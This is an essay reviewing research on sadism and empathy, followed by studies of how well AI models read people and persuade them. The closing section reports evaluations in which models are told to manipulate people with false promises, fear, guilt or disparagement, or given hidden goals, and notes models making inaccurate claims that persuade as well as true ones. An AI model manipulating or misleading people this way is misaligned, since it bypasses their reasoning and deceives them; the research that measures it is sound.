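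Fritz Breithaupt thinks some people enjoy the act of sharing another person's suffering. Near the start of *The Dark Sides of Empathy*, he quotes an anonymous online comment from 2015. The commenter had been struck by a line from the television series *Hannibal* saying that extreme cruelty requires a high level of empathy. He writes that when he has sadistic thoughts about someone, he can understand and feel the pain and fear the person would go through, and that the stronger the suffering he imagines, the greater his gratification. Breithaupt concludes that sadism comes from a wish for more empathy rather than a lack of it.

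One anonymous comment about fantasies is weak evidence for this. The man says he feels the other person's fear, but he also says it arouses him, and a frightened person is not usually in that state. He may be imagining the fear vividly and responding with his own excitement. In that case, he has a strong sense of the victim's suffering but does not share it.

Breithaupt calls the general phenomenon *empathic sadism*, a term he applies to schadenfreude, bullying, teasing and even the enjoyment of tragedies. In its most striking form, a person arranges someone else's suffering in order to share it. His earlier essay *Empathy for Empathy's Sake* (2015) describes people who manipulate others in order to predict and simulate their feelings. In a WFIU radio interview, *Fritz Breithaupt And The Dark Sides of Empathy*, he recalls teachers from his own schooldays who regularly called weak pupils to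 the blackboard to do maths or Latin, knowing they would fail in front of the class. He suggests that the teachers did this partly because they could be sure how the pupils felt, and could then relate to them.

Breithaupt acknowledges that the teachers may also have enjoyed their power. Some may have believed, wrongly, that shame makes children study. Nobody asked the teachers about their motives, so the example shows only what empathic sadism might look like.

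If sadists do share their victims' pain, Breithaupt suggests several reasons they might still feel pleasure. Some may mix up pain and pleasure. Others may enjoy being aroused, as audiences enjoy being moved by a sad film. He told WFIU that this could be more likely in people who otherwise feel little emotion and need the stimulation. Still others may enjoy being connected with another person, even when what they share is that person's misery.

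Explaining sadism by a desire for arousal or connection is difficult because sharing someone's joy should satisfy either desire just as well as sharing their suffering. Breithaupt himself counts giving presents as a benign way to set up a situation so as to share someone's feelings. A person who wants strong emotion, or company in it, could throw surprise parties. If he would happily switch to that from tormenting people, he does not enjoy suffering for its own sake, and his *w* may be zero. He is using people for excitement, which can be just as bad for them, but he is not a sadist in the sense the argument requires.

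Some people may be cruel because misery is easier to predict than other feelings. A teacher can't be sure that a pupil will like a present, but he can be nearly certain that she will hate failing in front of her friends. Suppose he reads her ordinary moods correctly half the time, but is right 95% of the time when she is stuck at the blackboard. If he wants to know what she is feeling, he has a reason to embarrass her, and the worse he is at reading ordinary moods, the stronger the reason. This is nearly the opposite of the popular view that sadists torment people because they read them so well. No evidence so far shows that many people are cruel because they read others poorly.

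Even here the sharing need not be accurate. Breithaupt says an observer may feel something quite different from the person observed. He describes a man who falls over a chair in a restaurant and cuts his hand on broken glass. An observer may wince at the cut before the man notices it. The man could be worrying about the business partner at his table, remembering how his siblings used to tease him, or wondering whether his recent clumsiness means Parkinson's disease. The observer's version of the experience is simpler and clearer than the man's own. A sadist who enjoyed the scene would probably enjoy that simpler version and might miss the fear of Parkinson's, which could be the worst part.

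A person who approves of someone's pain as a deserved punishment can be glad of it without sharing any of it, as many people were when they looked forward to Ted Bundy's execution. They enjoy the suffering itself, since a comfortable prison would have disappointed them, but they enjoy it only because they believe the person is guilty. If a woman is pleased to hear that the man jailed for robbing her mother is miserable, and then learns that he is innocent, her pleasure should turn to dismay. A sadist could go on enjoying the prisoner's misery, and might enjoy it more.

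## What experiments show about how sadists respond to suffering

Sadists tend to score low on empathy questionnaires, even though they have to be aware of someone's suffering to enjoy it. In a sample of 71 students, *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) found that more sadistic people reported much less empathic concern (a correlation of −0.56) and somewhat less perspective-taking (−0.24).

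Sadism is linked less strongly and less consistently to cognitive empathy than to concern. In *Articulating the Heart of Darkness*, Lasko (2021) gave about 500 students three sadism scales and sorted the scales' statements into four groups. Students who scored higher on any group reported sharing other people's feelings less. Only one group was related to cognitive empathy, and only weakly.

Some of the negative link between sadism and empathy is built into the questionnaires. *Sadism*, a narrative review, argues that the "Unempathic" statements in one popular scale describe psychopathy better than sadism. A person who agrees with "I have tormented others without feeling remorse" gets a higher sadism score, and will probably also report little concern for others. To learn whether sadists respond to suffering, researchers have to present them with a possible victim.

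### Killing insects and blasting strangers with noise

Buckels and her colleagues offered 71 students a choice of four unpleasant jobs: killing insects, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring the pain of ice water. Students who chose killing received a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. They were told to drop each bug in, force down the lid and grind it up. The machine made a crunching noise, but a hidden barrier kept the insects away from the blades, so none died.

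Nineteen students chose to kill, 19 to help with the killing, 24 to clean toilets and nine to endure the ice water. The odds of making a more sadistic choice roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in sadism, after the researchers controlled for the other dark traits, gender and fear of insects. The result is rather fragile, because it was not statistically significant without the controls for gender and fear (p = .10).

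Among the more sadistic students, those who killed insects reported more pleasure afterwards than those who did not. But the students chose their own tasks, so those who chose to kill insects may have been in a better mood to begin with. Buckels and colleagues also suggest that some sadistic students regretted passing up the chance to kill.

It is unclear whether suffering contributed to the pleasure. A pill bug in a grinder shows no distress that a student could see, and someone might enjoy the crunch without thinking about the insect. But how people think of the insect seems to matter. *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a 2023 review, describes an earlier killing task in which participants who saw themselves as more similar to the insects killed fewer of them.

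To test behavior toward a human victim, the researchers had another 71 students play a computer game. Students competed to press a button faster than an opponent in another room, and the winner of each round could blast the loser with noise. The opponent was fictitious, and the computer always chose a noise level of zero for the student, so nobody had anything to retaliate for. In one version, students could deliver their blasts immediately. In the other, they first had to count how often a particular letter appeared in several paragraphs of nonsense.

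When students could blast an opponent with noise without any effort, those higher in psychopathy, sadism or narcissism gave stronger blasts (correlations of 0.62, 0.57 and 0.39). More sadistic students also tended to turn up the volume once they saw that the opponent would not retaliate. When students had to count letters before they could blast the opponent, sadism was the only dark trait clearly related to how often they chose to do so (0.40). The correlation for psychopathy was 0.22, but only 39 students were in this version, so the gap between the two traits could easily be due to chance. The result for sadism was only marginal (p = .08) after the researchers controlled for the other dark traits.

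The students who counted letters for the chance to hurt a harmless stranger evidently wanted something from it. But they never saw or heard the stranger flinch, so they may have enjoyed the feeling of power rather than the stranger's pain.

PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure* describes a later study in which some people enjoyed causing harm. Those most likely to enjoy it were high in psychopathy, especially in the emotional detachment that psychologists call coldheartedness. On the face of it, these are also the people least likely to share a victim's feelings.

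### Pleasure that depends on the victim's pain

The psychologist David Chester and two colleagues tested more directly whether sadists care about suffering. In *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (2019), they report eight studies with 2,255 participants in total. Some participants chose how loudly and for how long to play harsh noise into another person's headphones, and others chose how much hot sauce to give someone who hated spicy food. More sadistic people were more aggressive, even after the researchers accounted for impulsivity and other dark traits, and enjoyed the aggression more during the act.

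In the most informative study, the researchers told half of the participants that the noise had given the victim a painful migraine, and the other half that it had been only a little annoying. According to Chester's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the more sadistic participants reported more pleasure than other people only if they thought the victim had suffered. If they heard that the noise had done no harm, they reported less pleasure than other people did.

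This is good evidence that sadists enjoy the suffering itself. The noise and the power to inflict it were the same in both conditions, so if participants had enjoyed only those, the news about the migraine should have made no difference. The result also fits the case of the sadist fooled by an actor, whose pleasure depends on what he believes. However, the researchers told participants how the victim felt, so the experiment does not show whether sadists are good at recognizing suffering from a face or voice.

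Chester suggests that showing sadists that their victims are not really suffering may discourage them, though he adds that this needs testing before anyone uses it as a treatment. A bully who learns that an insult had no effect may give up, but he may also look for a worse one.

Lasko, whose supervisor was Chester, had 220 students play an online game in which they could earn points, protect their points or steal an opponent's. More sadistic students were no more likely to steal. Most students did not think that losing points had hurt anyone, and their average rating of the opponents' suffering was about 2.1 on a seven-point scale. This might explain the result, because if sadists want to cause pain, they have little reason to steal from someone who won't mind. But when Lasko left out the students who saw no harm in the thefts, sadism still did not predict stealing. The remaining students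 may have thought the harm too slight to be worth the trouble, or the explanation may be wrong.

The pleasure doesn't seem to last. In Chester's studies, more sadistic people felt sadder and angrier soon after hurting someone. He compares this to a hangover and speculates that some sadists may look for another victim to relieve it, as an alcoholic might have another drink. Violent video games may be different. *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games* describes an experiment in which more sadistic players were in a better mood and had fewer negative feelings after a violent game. A game has no real victim, so sadists may feel worse after hurting a real person because of delayed guilt or shared distress. Nobody has shown this, and the bad mood could just as well come from the fun being over.

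All these results rely on people honestly reporting how much they enjoyed themselves. A bodily measure such as the startle reflex, which is usually stronger when people are looking at something unpleasant, would be harder to fake. *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* reports weaker startle responses to violent images in people with these traits. But a weak startle could mean either that someone enjoys the image or that they are too callous to be bothered by it, and research on sadism needs to tell these apart.

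### Whom sadists hurt and whom they blame

Chester's research is also the basis for Siamro and Jordan's claim that everyday sadists attack whether or not the target looks distressed. This may seem to conflict with the migraine study. If sadists' pleasure depends on how a person feels, one would expect them to consider those feelings when choosing whom to hurt.

The two findings are compatible, because a sadist can be indifferent to a victim's mood before an attack and still care a lot about whether the attack hurts. In the model with *w*, a sadist values the estimated *change* in the other person's welfare. Suppose an insult would bring a cheerful colleague down from 8 to 3 and a miserable one from 4 to −1. Both lose 5 units, so a sadist with a *w* of −0.5 gains 2.5 from insulting either and has no reason to prefer one.

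Sadists also seem to be unselective about whom they target. Chester found that they were often as aggressive towards innocent people as towards people who had insulted or rejected them. *Sadism in the context of intergroup aggression* reports three studies of hostility between British and Irish people, with 755 participants. British participants' sadism was as strongly linked to aggression against other Britons as against the Irish.

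Siamro and Jordan also tested whether the victim's mood matters. They asked 378 Canadian students to imagine harming people in several short scenarios. In some, the victim was visibly emotional, for example proud of an achievement that the student then belittled. In others, the victim showed no clear emotion before the student did something like mock their appearance. More sadistic students were more willing to do both kinds of harm (correlations of 0.37 and 0.44). Affective sadism, or going after people *because* they are happy or upset, predicted willingness to hurt the emotional victims better than everyday sadism did. But the two forms of sadism often occur together (a correlation of 0.56), and the students only imagined what they would do.

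Sadists may also judge victims differently. In *I Like It Because It Hurts You*, Sassenrath, Keller and colleagues (2024) studied this in 2,653 people. Participants in the first set of surveys read short accounts of events such as school bullying, online abuse and sexual assault. They then rated statements such as "I couldn't resist a little smile" and said whether the victim's behaviour had partly caused what happened.

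More sadistic people blamed the victims more in all seven samples. The correlation was 0.52 among 322 people in Germany, 0.44 among 96 British police officers and 0.18 among 170 people in the Philippines. Few participants admitted to much amusement. On a seven-point scale, the average was 1.6 in the German sample and 1.2 among the police. In a further study, 273 people answered questions on their phones three times a day for ten days about suffering they had come across. Sadism, pleasure and blame were linked in that study too, and the link was not reliably weaker when the victim was someone close to the participant.

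Sassenrath and colleagues think sadists blame victims because they enjoy the suffering and feel little concern. The influence could also run the other way, since someone who already believes a victim brought the attack on herself may feel freer to smile. Unlike a sadist, that person might stop smiling on learning that the victim was blameless. Researchers can't distinguish these two kinds of people with the surveys, but they could by telling participants afterwards that the victim had done nothing to provoke the attack and seeing who stops smiling.

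Another result from the same project is hard to reconcile with the idea that sadists pay close attention to suffering. PsyPost's *Sadistic pleasure influences victim blaming, study finds* reports that among 314 people who read about a sexual assault, the more sadistic ones remembered fewer details. But the researchers had asked for details that would help to catch the attacker, so the more sadistic participants may not have tried very hard.

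### Counter-empathy and aggression

Siamro and Jordan argue that psychologists have paid too much attention to missing empathy and too little to its opposite. They ran five studies with 1,878 people to develop a questionnaire for counter-empathy, the Various Indices of Counter-Empathy. It has ten statements for each of their three dimensions:

- *Schadenfreude*, as in "It can be satisfying when someone else gets fired"
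- *Gluckschmerz*, as in "When a friend receives compliments, I feel secretly annoyed"
- *Affective sadism*, as in "When someone is excited, I imagine ways I could spoil their fun"

The researchers had expected four dimensions, with separate ones for making sad people sadder and for spoiling people's happiness. But judging by their answers, people who did one mostly did the other, which left three dimensions. These overlap but are not the same, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.61.

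Some of the schadenfreude statements are mild enough to apply to many kind people, such as those about watching "fail" videos or liking films with unhappy endings. In one study, people's schadenfreude scores did not predict whether they would be pleased by the misfortunes they read about. The scores did predict this in a follow-up with different stories, which the researchers presented as real diary entries. Affective sadism is much rarer. Average scores were 1.3 to 1.4 on a seven-point scale, so most people strongly disagreed with nearly every statement about it.

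Counter-empathy is not just very low empathy, because the two are far from perfectly opposed. Among 392 American adults, counter-empathy correlated at −0.52 with sharing others' feelings and at −0.20 with cognitive empathy. Among students who completed a different empathy questionnaire, counter-empathy and empathy were unrelated. Many people who share few feelings therefore have no particular liking for others' pain.

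Siamro and Jordan then predicted the American adults' aggression scores from two empathy questionnaires and checked how much adding counter-empathy improved the predictions. Counter-empathy made a larger independent contribution than either empathy questionnaire. They suggest that empathy and aggression are so weakly related partly because a low empathy score doesn't distinguish indifferent people, who have no wish to hurt anyone, from people who would enjoy it.

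The explanation is plausible, but counter-empathy is not a strong predictor either. Its correlation with physical aggression was 0.29, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation in that aggression. Participants also rated their own aggression, and people willing to admit they enjoy others' humiliation may be equally willing to admit they are aggressive. Siamro and Jordan call for studies of actual behaviour.

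Schadenfreude was more closely related to physical aggression than affective sadism was (0.36 against 0.19), which is also surprising because affective sadism is the one that involves doing something to the victim. Perhaps so few people admitted to affective sadism that its scores varied too little to show a stronger relationship. Parton and Chester (2022) used other scales in a study of 322 students and found the more expected pattern, in which sadism was more strongly related to physical aggressiveness than schadenfreude was. They concluded that sadism is best seen as one part of a broader tendency towards schadenfreude. They say it is still unknown how a person gets from enjoying misfortune to causing it.

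### How the ACME turns enjoyment into low empathy

Researchers can easily misread the link between sadism and empathy because of how a common questionnaire, the Affective and Cognitive Measure of Empathy (ACME), is scored. People rate 36 statements, in three sets of twelve, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *Cognitive empathy* covers statements such as "I can tell when someone is afraid". *Affective resonance* covers sharing and caring, as in "I feel awful when I hurt someone's feelings". *Affective dissonance* covers enjoying others' distress or resenting their happiness, as in "I get a kick out of making other people feel stupid".

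Despite its name, a high score for affective dissonance means little pleasure in others' pain. The scoring key reverses all twelve statements, so someone who strongly agrees that they get a kick out of making people feel stupid receives 1 point, and someone who strongly disagrees receives 5. The students in Lasko's first study averaged 4.3, so they reported very little enjoyment of others' pain.

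The scoring of affective dissonance confuses even specialists. Lasko expected sadistic people to score higher on it and described the strong negative correlation she found as contrary to expectations, though the scoring key makes a negative correlation the expected result. Siamro and Jordan report a *positive* correlation of 0.74 between the same set of statements and counter-empathy, so they presumably scored it in the other direction. Anyone who compares ACME results, including those of AI models, has to check the direction of scoring.

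The reversal also affects the total score. Suppose two men both average 4 for cognitive empathy and 2 for affective resonance. One is indifferent to other people's pain and scores 5 on affective dissonance, while the other loves it and scores 1. Their overall averages are 3.7 and 2.3. By this measure the sadist has much less empathy, although both men report reading and sharing other people's feelings equally well.

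Comparing the ACME with a sadism scale raises a further problem. Siamro and Jordan count five of the ACME's twelve dissonance statements as everyday sadism, including one about wanting to hurt certain people if there were no risk of being caught. A strong correlation between the two questionnaires is therefore partly due to overlap in their content.

### Whether sadists read suffering well

Separating the parts of empathy mostly resolves the puzzle of why sadists score low on it. A person who doesn't share a victim's distress may feel nothing or may feel delight, and either way he will score low on a questionnaire about sharing others' feelings. Low empathic concern is even less surprising in someone who wants other people to suffer.

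A sadist needs enough cognitive empathy to have some idea of what his victims feel, but he doesn't need more of it than other people have. Buckels and colleagues found a correlation of −0.24 between sadism and perspective-taking. Even so, if both traits follow a bell curve, about 42% of people with above-average sadism are also above average in perspective-taking.

These scores also do not measure how well people read others. On perspective-taking scales, people mostly report how often they try to see things from someone else's point of view, and a sadist may understand his victim well without often trying to see hers. On the ACME, people rate how good they are at recognising feelings, but these ratings are a very poor guide to their performance. The existing results are compatible with sadists being worse than average at reading suffering, about average, or unusually good at it when they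 are enjoying themselves.

None of these experiments compared what a sadist thinks a victim feels with what the victim actually feels, and in the noise game there was no victim to ask. To make that comparison, researchers could film volunteers with their hands in ice water while the volunteers rate their own pain from moment to moment. Other people would watch the films, estimate the pain, and report how much pleasure and distress they felt themselves. Some of the volunteers could hide their pain, and others could put their hands in warm water and pretend to be in pain.

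If sadists are unusually perceptive, their estimates should be closer than other people's to the volunteers' ratings, and the pretenders should fool them less often. If they only need to *believe* that someone is suffering, their pleasure should rise with their own estimates, even when those are wrong. The researchers could also let viewers choose which of several mildly unpleasant things to do to the next volunteer, then ask that volunteer how bad it was. This would show whether the sadists who read pain more accurately also caused more of it.

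## Whether AI that reads its listeners persuades them better

None of the experiments on sadists measured how accurately the sadists read their victims, but researchers have measured both how well AI models read people and how well they persuade them. *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (Lachman, 2026) describes a common fear that a chatbot will notice that someone is lonely or angry and change its approach to exploit the feeling. Lachman writes that personalised content is 65% more persuasive than messages from humans or from AI that doesn't personalise.

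AI models can read people fairly well, at least in writing, but it is much less clear that this makes them more persuasive. Most experiments on the question gave the AI facts or opinions about its listener and did not test whether it could follow the listener's feelings.

### How well models infer emotions and beliefs

Most studies of emotional insight in AI test language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) gave several of them psychological tests designed for people. One test describes a situation and asks what someone in it would feel. GPT-4o answered 80% of the questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 71%, while psychology students in Sydney averaged 71%.

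The same three models got full marks for explaining stories about white lies, double bluffs and misunderstandings. But the best human group in that comparison was a class of British eight-year-olds, so the result shows little about how the models compare with adults. The models did worse with pictures of facial expressions. GPT-4o recognised every sad expression but only half of the fearful ones, while master's students in Milan recognised 67% of the fearful ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised a quarter of the sad expressions.

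All three models date from 2024, and newer ones probably do better. A more lasting problem is that a test question presents the relevant facts clearly, while a real person may hide them or mention them in passing.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, examined how a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, represents a user's emotion internally. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which turns it into long lists of numbers. The researchers gave the model 4,000 short descriptions of events, each labelled with one of ten emotions. For example, "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball" was labelled "angry". They then trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the numbers at each layer.

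The classifier did best at layer 11, where it classified 63.6% of new descriptions correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. But a classifier that looked only at the words in each description was right 54.6% of the time, so much of the information the researchers found inside the model was already in the users' choice of words.

While writing its replies, the model gave emotional words in the user's message 1.89 times as much attention as the other words. Attention measures how heavily a model draws on each earlier word. The replies matched the user's emotion less closely than the message had, especially when the user was angry or furious. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a calm reply may be better for an angry person. The study doesn't show that the model used the emotion to choose what to write. To test that, researchers would have to alter the model's internal representation of the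 emotion and see whether the reply changed.

### A persuasion game with hidden preferences

Reading people should help a persuader most when nobody has told him what they want. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested this with a game called MindGames. The persuader tries to get a listener to choose a particular one of three proposals. The listener knows only some of the proposals' effects. The persuader knows all of them and can reveal as many as he likes, but he cannot lie.

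In one round, the persuader wants proposal A and the listener prefers C. The listener dislikes fast AI development and likes public trust. If the persuader reveals that A slows development and C speeds it up, the listener switches to A. But if the persuader also reveals that B slows development and increases trust, the listener chooses B. Revealing everything fails, so the persuader has to work out which facts to reveal.

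The listener was a bot that always chose the proposal that best suited its assigned preferences, given what it knew. It answered questions about its knowledge and preferences but never volunteered anything. Some persuaders could see this information from the start, and the others had to ask for it.

OpenAI's o1-preview was very good at using a listener's preferences but bad at finding them out. When this information was hidden, the 124 human players persuaded the listener, a bot, 29% of the time, and o1-preview did no better than chance. When it was visible, o1-preview succeeded 78% of the time and people 22%.

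In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried a newer model, o3, and then replaced the bot with human listeners. In one version the listeners followed preferences the researchers had assigned them, and in another they followed their own. The table gives the share of games in which the persuader succeeded.

| Listener | o3, preferences hidden | People, preferences hidden | o3, preferences visible | People, preferences visible |
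|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When the listener's preferences were hidden, o3 hardly ever persuaded the bot, but it persuaded human listeners at least as often as human persuaders did. It did this without finding out much about them. When listeners followed their own preferences, o3 asked about their knowledge or wishes only 0.6 times per game, while human persuaders asked 1.3 times. o3 also revealed about twice as many facts as human persuaders did.

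Human listeners may have made the persuader's task easier by mentioning what they cared about. When two proposals were equally good for them, they could also agree to the persuader's choice, whereas the bot always kept its original one. In the games with assigned preferences, the human listeners' choices were never worse for them than the bot's would have been, so they were not simply gullible.

Seeing people's real preferences seems to have helped o3 a great deal, raising its success rate from 43% to 94%, but the higher figure comes from only 18 games. The researchers excluded more than half of the games in that experiment, mostly because listeners' first choices didn't match their reported preferences. Under looser exclusion rules, the rise was not statistically significant. When preferences were assigned, the rise was smaller, from 51% to 66%, and could be due to chance.

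### A persuader trained to track its listener

In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) built an AI persuader that tracks what its listener thinks. The persuader first lists likely objections to its claim. Before each reply, a separate program reads the conversation and estimates how much the listener agrees with each objection. The researchers trained the persuader by trial and error, rewarding replies that moved the listener closer to agreeing with its claim.

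One version, built on a small model, shifted its listeners' agreement by an average of 17.5 points out of 100, compared with 12.5 for the much larger GPT-4o. The same small model reached 14.6 points with similar training but no information about the listener, so about two-fifths of the lead came from the training alone. On these averages, tracking the listener increased the shift by about 20%, and by about 12% for a second small model. Both increases are smaller than the 26% that Han and colleagues give in their text. With one of the study's three listeners, the first model did slightly worse when it tracked the listener.

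The estimates also didn't help a small model that had not learned to use them. When the researchers added them to its instructions, the model shifted agreement by 8.2 points, compared with 8.4 without them.

All the listeners in these tests were AI models. People who read the conversations could usually tell what attitude a listener ended up with, but this doesn't show that the same arguments would have persuaded human listeners. ToMAP tracks opinions, not feelings. After training, it made more concessions, looked for common ground more often, and relied less on emotional appeals.

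### What a personal profile adds

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested a simpler kind of knowledge. They had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these details to make its arguments more convincing.

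Participants rated their agreement before and after the debate. When GPT-4 had the profile, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more were 81% higher than with a human opponent who had no profile. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time. This does not mean that its arguments were 64% more persuasive, and Lachman's 65% may be a garbled version of this figure. Without a profile, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a person, and having a profile did not clearly help human debaters.

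Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the profile than without it (p = .04). In an *Author Correction* (2026), they changed the value to .07, citing a calculation error. The estimated benefit of the profile is still large, a 49% increase in the odds, but the uncertainty ranges from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. The study shows that GPT-4 with a profile beat human debaters, but it doesn't establish that the profile was the reason. GPT-4's arguments also had much the same emotional tone and analytical style with or without the profile.

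*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise estimate from a much larger study. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 models, the most advanced of which were GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

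The researchers tried three ways of personalising the arguments. The simplest was to give the model the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it. The other two used this information and nine further facts, such as age and party, to train the model or to choose among its possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the change in opinion, and no method added more than one point, so it mattered less than other changes did.

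| Change to the AI persuader | Points added |
|---|---|
| Personalising its arguments | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing its replies with a program trained to predict persuasion (freely available models only) | 2.3 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

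Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked best of the eight instructions the researchers compared. Another instruction was to use deep canvassing, in which a campaigner draws out people's own experiences and listens before arguing. It worked less well than just telling the models to be as persuasive as possible. The models may have been bad at deep canvassing, but there was no sign that an attentive style made them more persuasive.

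The experiment measured what a person's details added at the start of a conversation, so these results don't show that reading a listener is useless. Even without personal information, a model could read everything the participant wrote, and conversations lasted seven turns on average. The participant would probably have mentioned some of those details anyway, and a good reader could have inferred others.

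### Persuading people by volume

Newer models can persuade people better than experts can, but apparently not because they understand people better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against ordinary people, professional canvassers and champion debaters. AI shifted opinions by about 14 points, compared with about 8 for the debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000.

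The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The researchers then limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, which cut the factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. They also let the debaters practise against the AI. After these changes, the AI and the debaters were equally persuasive.

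Participants thought the restricted AI made weaker arguments and taught them less. These two ratings fell by almost 12 points out of 100, while their sense of being understood fell by about 7. Information therefore seems to have mattered more than feeling understood. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two, though, because a short reply also leaves less room to respond to what someone has said. Among the human persuaders, those who relied mainly on stories, shared values or reflective listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

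Research on conspiracy beliefs supports the same conclusion. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this finding as evidence that information persuades. But supplying evidence may require some cognitive empathy. If a man thinks the moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave, an AI has to learn that this is his reason before it can give him the explanation he needs.

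An AI that makes enough claims can get by without this kind of insight. Suppose that only one claim in twenty would sway a particular listener, and the persuader can't tell which. The chance that at least one of *n* claims works is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 5% chance of persuading a listener, the chance that at least one succeeds is 46% with 12 claims and 85% with 37. A persuader who understood the listener perfectly would need only one claim. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this higher chance of success as one possible reason that the number of claims matters. Another is that people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

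The debaters may have chosen their claims better than the AI did. Even after coaching, they made fewer than five factual claims per conversation, yet they persuaded as well as a restricted AI that made about 12. That would fit the idea that skilled people read their listeners and choose arguments to suit them. But the researchers did not measure how well the claims suited each listener, and the debaters may have had another advantage, such as better reasoning between the claims.

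AI was also better at getting people to act. In a further experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. But they also rated it higher on everything else, including the quality of its arguments, so they may just have had a good overall impression of whoever convinced them.

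When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Why the studies disagree

Knowing the listener makes a large difference in MindGames and a very small one in the British political conversations. The main reason is probably that choosing the wrong argument hurts a persuader more in MindGames.

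In the earlier model of skill and motive, reading someone correctly matters only if a response that fits them works better than one that doesn't. Suppose a well-chosen argument shifts someone's opinion by 10 points and an ordinary one shifts it by 9. If a persuader goes from choosing correctly 50% of the time to 90%, the average shift grows by only 0.4 points, about what Hackenburg and colleagues found for personalisation in 2025. If an ordinary argument has no effect, the same improvement adds 4 points.

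MindGames is closer to the second case, since revealing the wrong fact can lead the listener to choose another proposal. So was the human negotiation over a petrol station, where the two sides could agree only if they discovered that the seller would need a job. Conversations about public policy usually allow many respectable arguments for each side, and an untailored argument may persuade the listener nearly as well as a tailored one.

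The persuaders also had different information about their listeners. In MindGames, o3 was given exactly which outcomes its listener wanted, while GPT-4 in Salvi's debates had only facts such as the participant's age and politics. Such facts are a poor guide to what someone is feeling. The woman who joked about losing her job might be frightened or ashamed, and her age and education would not reveal which. Her mood could also change during the conversation, and an attentive persuader would notice.

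None of these experiments varied how well the AI followed its listener's emotions, so they do not directly test the fear that Lachman describes. Researchers could test it by giving two copies of a model the same facts and the same length limit. One copy would receive an accurate running estimate of the listener's mood, and the other an estimate taken from someone else's conversation. If the first copy persuaded more people, the difference would come from its reading of their feelings.

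### From persuasion to manipulation

An AI can persuade people without manipulating them by giving them true and relevant evidence. But in the 2025 political study, telling models to use facts made some of the most persuasive ones less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of claims by the newer version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions.

In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up. An AI can therefore mislead people on a large scale without any insight into their feelings.

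Google DeepMind has tested manipulation more directly. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason. They tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe investment and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements.

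In one condition, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques, such as false promises and appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one side. The researchers then checked whether people's opinions had changed and whether they would act on them, for example by giving up part of their bonus.

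When told to manipulate, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies in the policy conversations, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. But the two versions were about equally effective on policy. In the tasks about money and health, the version told to manipulate did better on some measures, though most showed no clear difference.

People were less likely to accept the model's view when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other people or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations. Appeals to fear may put people off, or the model may have used them mainly with people who were already resisting. Reading people might make manipulation more effective partly by letting a manipulator tell these two situations apart and so know when to stop.

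Akbulut and colleagues did not test highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people, or settings such as romance and companionship. Such research is difficult to do ethically because it could harm the participants. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation over several turns of conversation, avoids this risk by using an AI in place of the victim to study emotional coercion and the exploitation of psychological weaknesses. But an artificial victim may not behave like a real one. When Akbulut's team generated artificial conversations, the model used manipulative techniques more often than it did with people.

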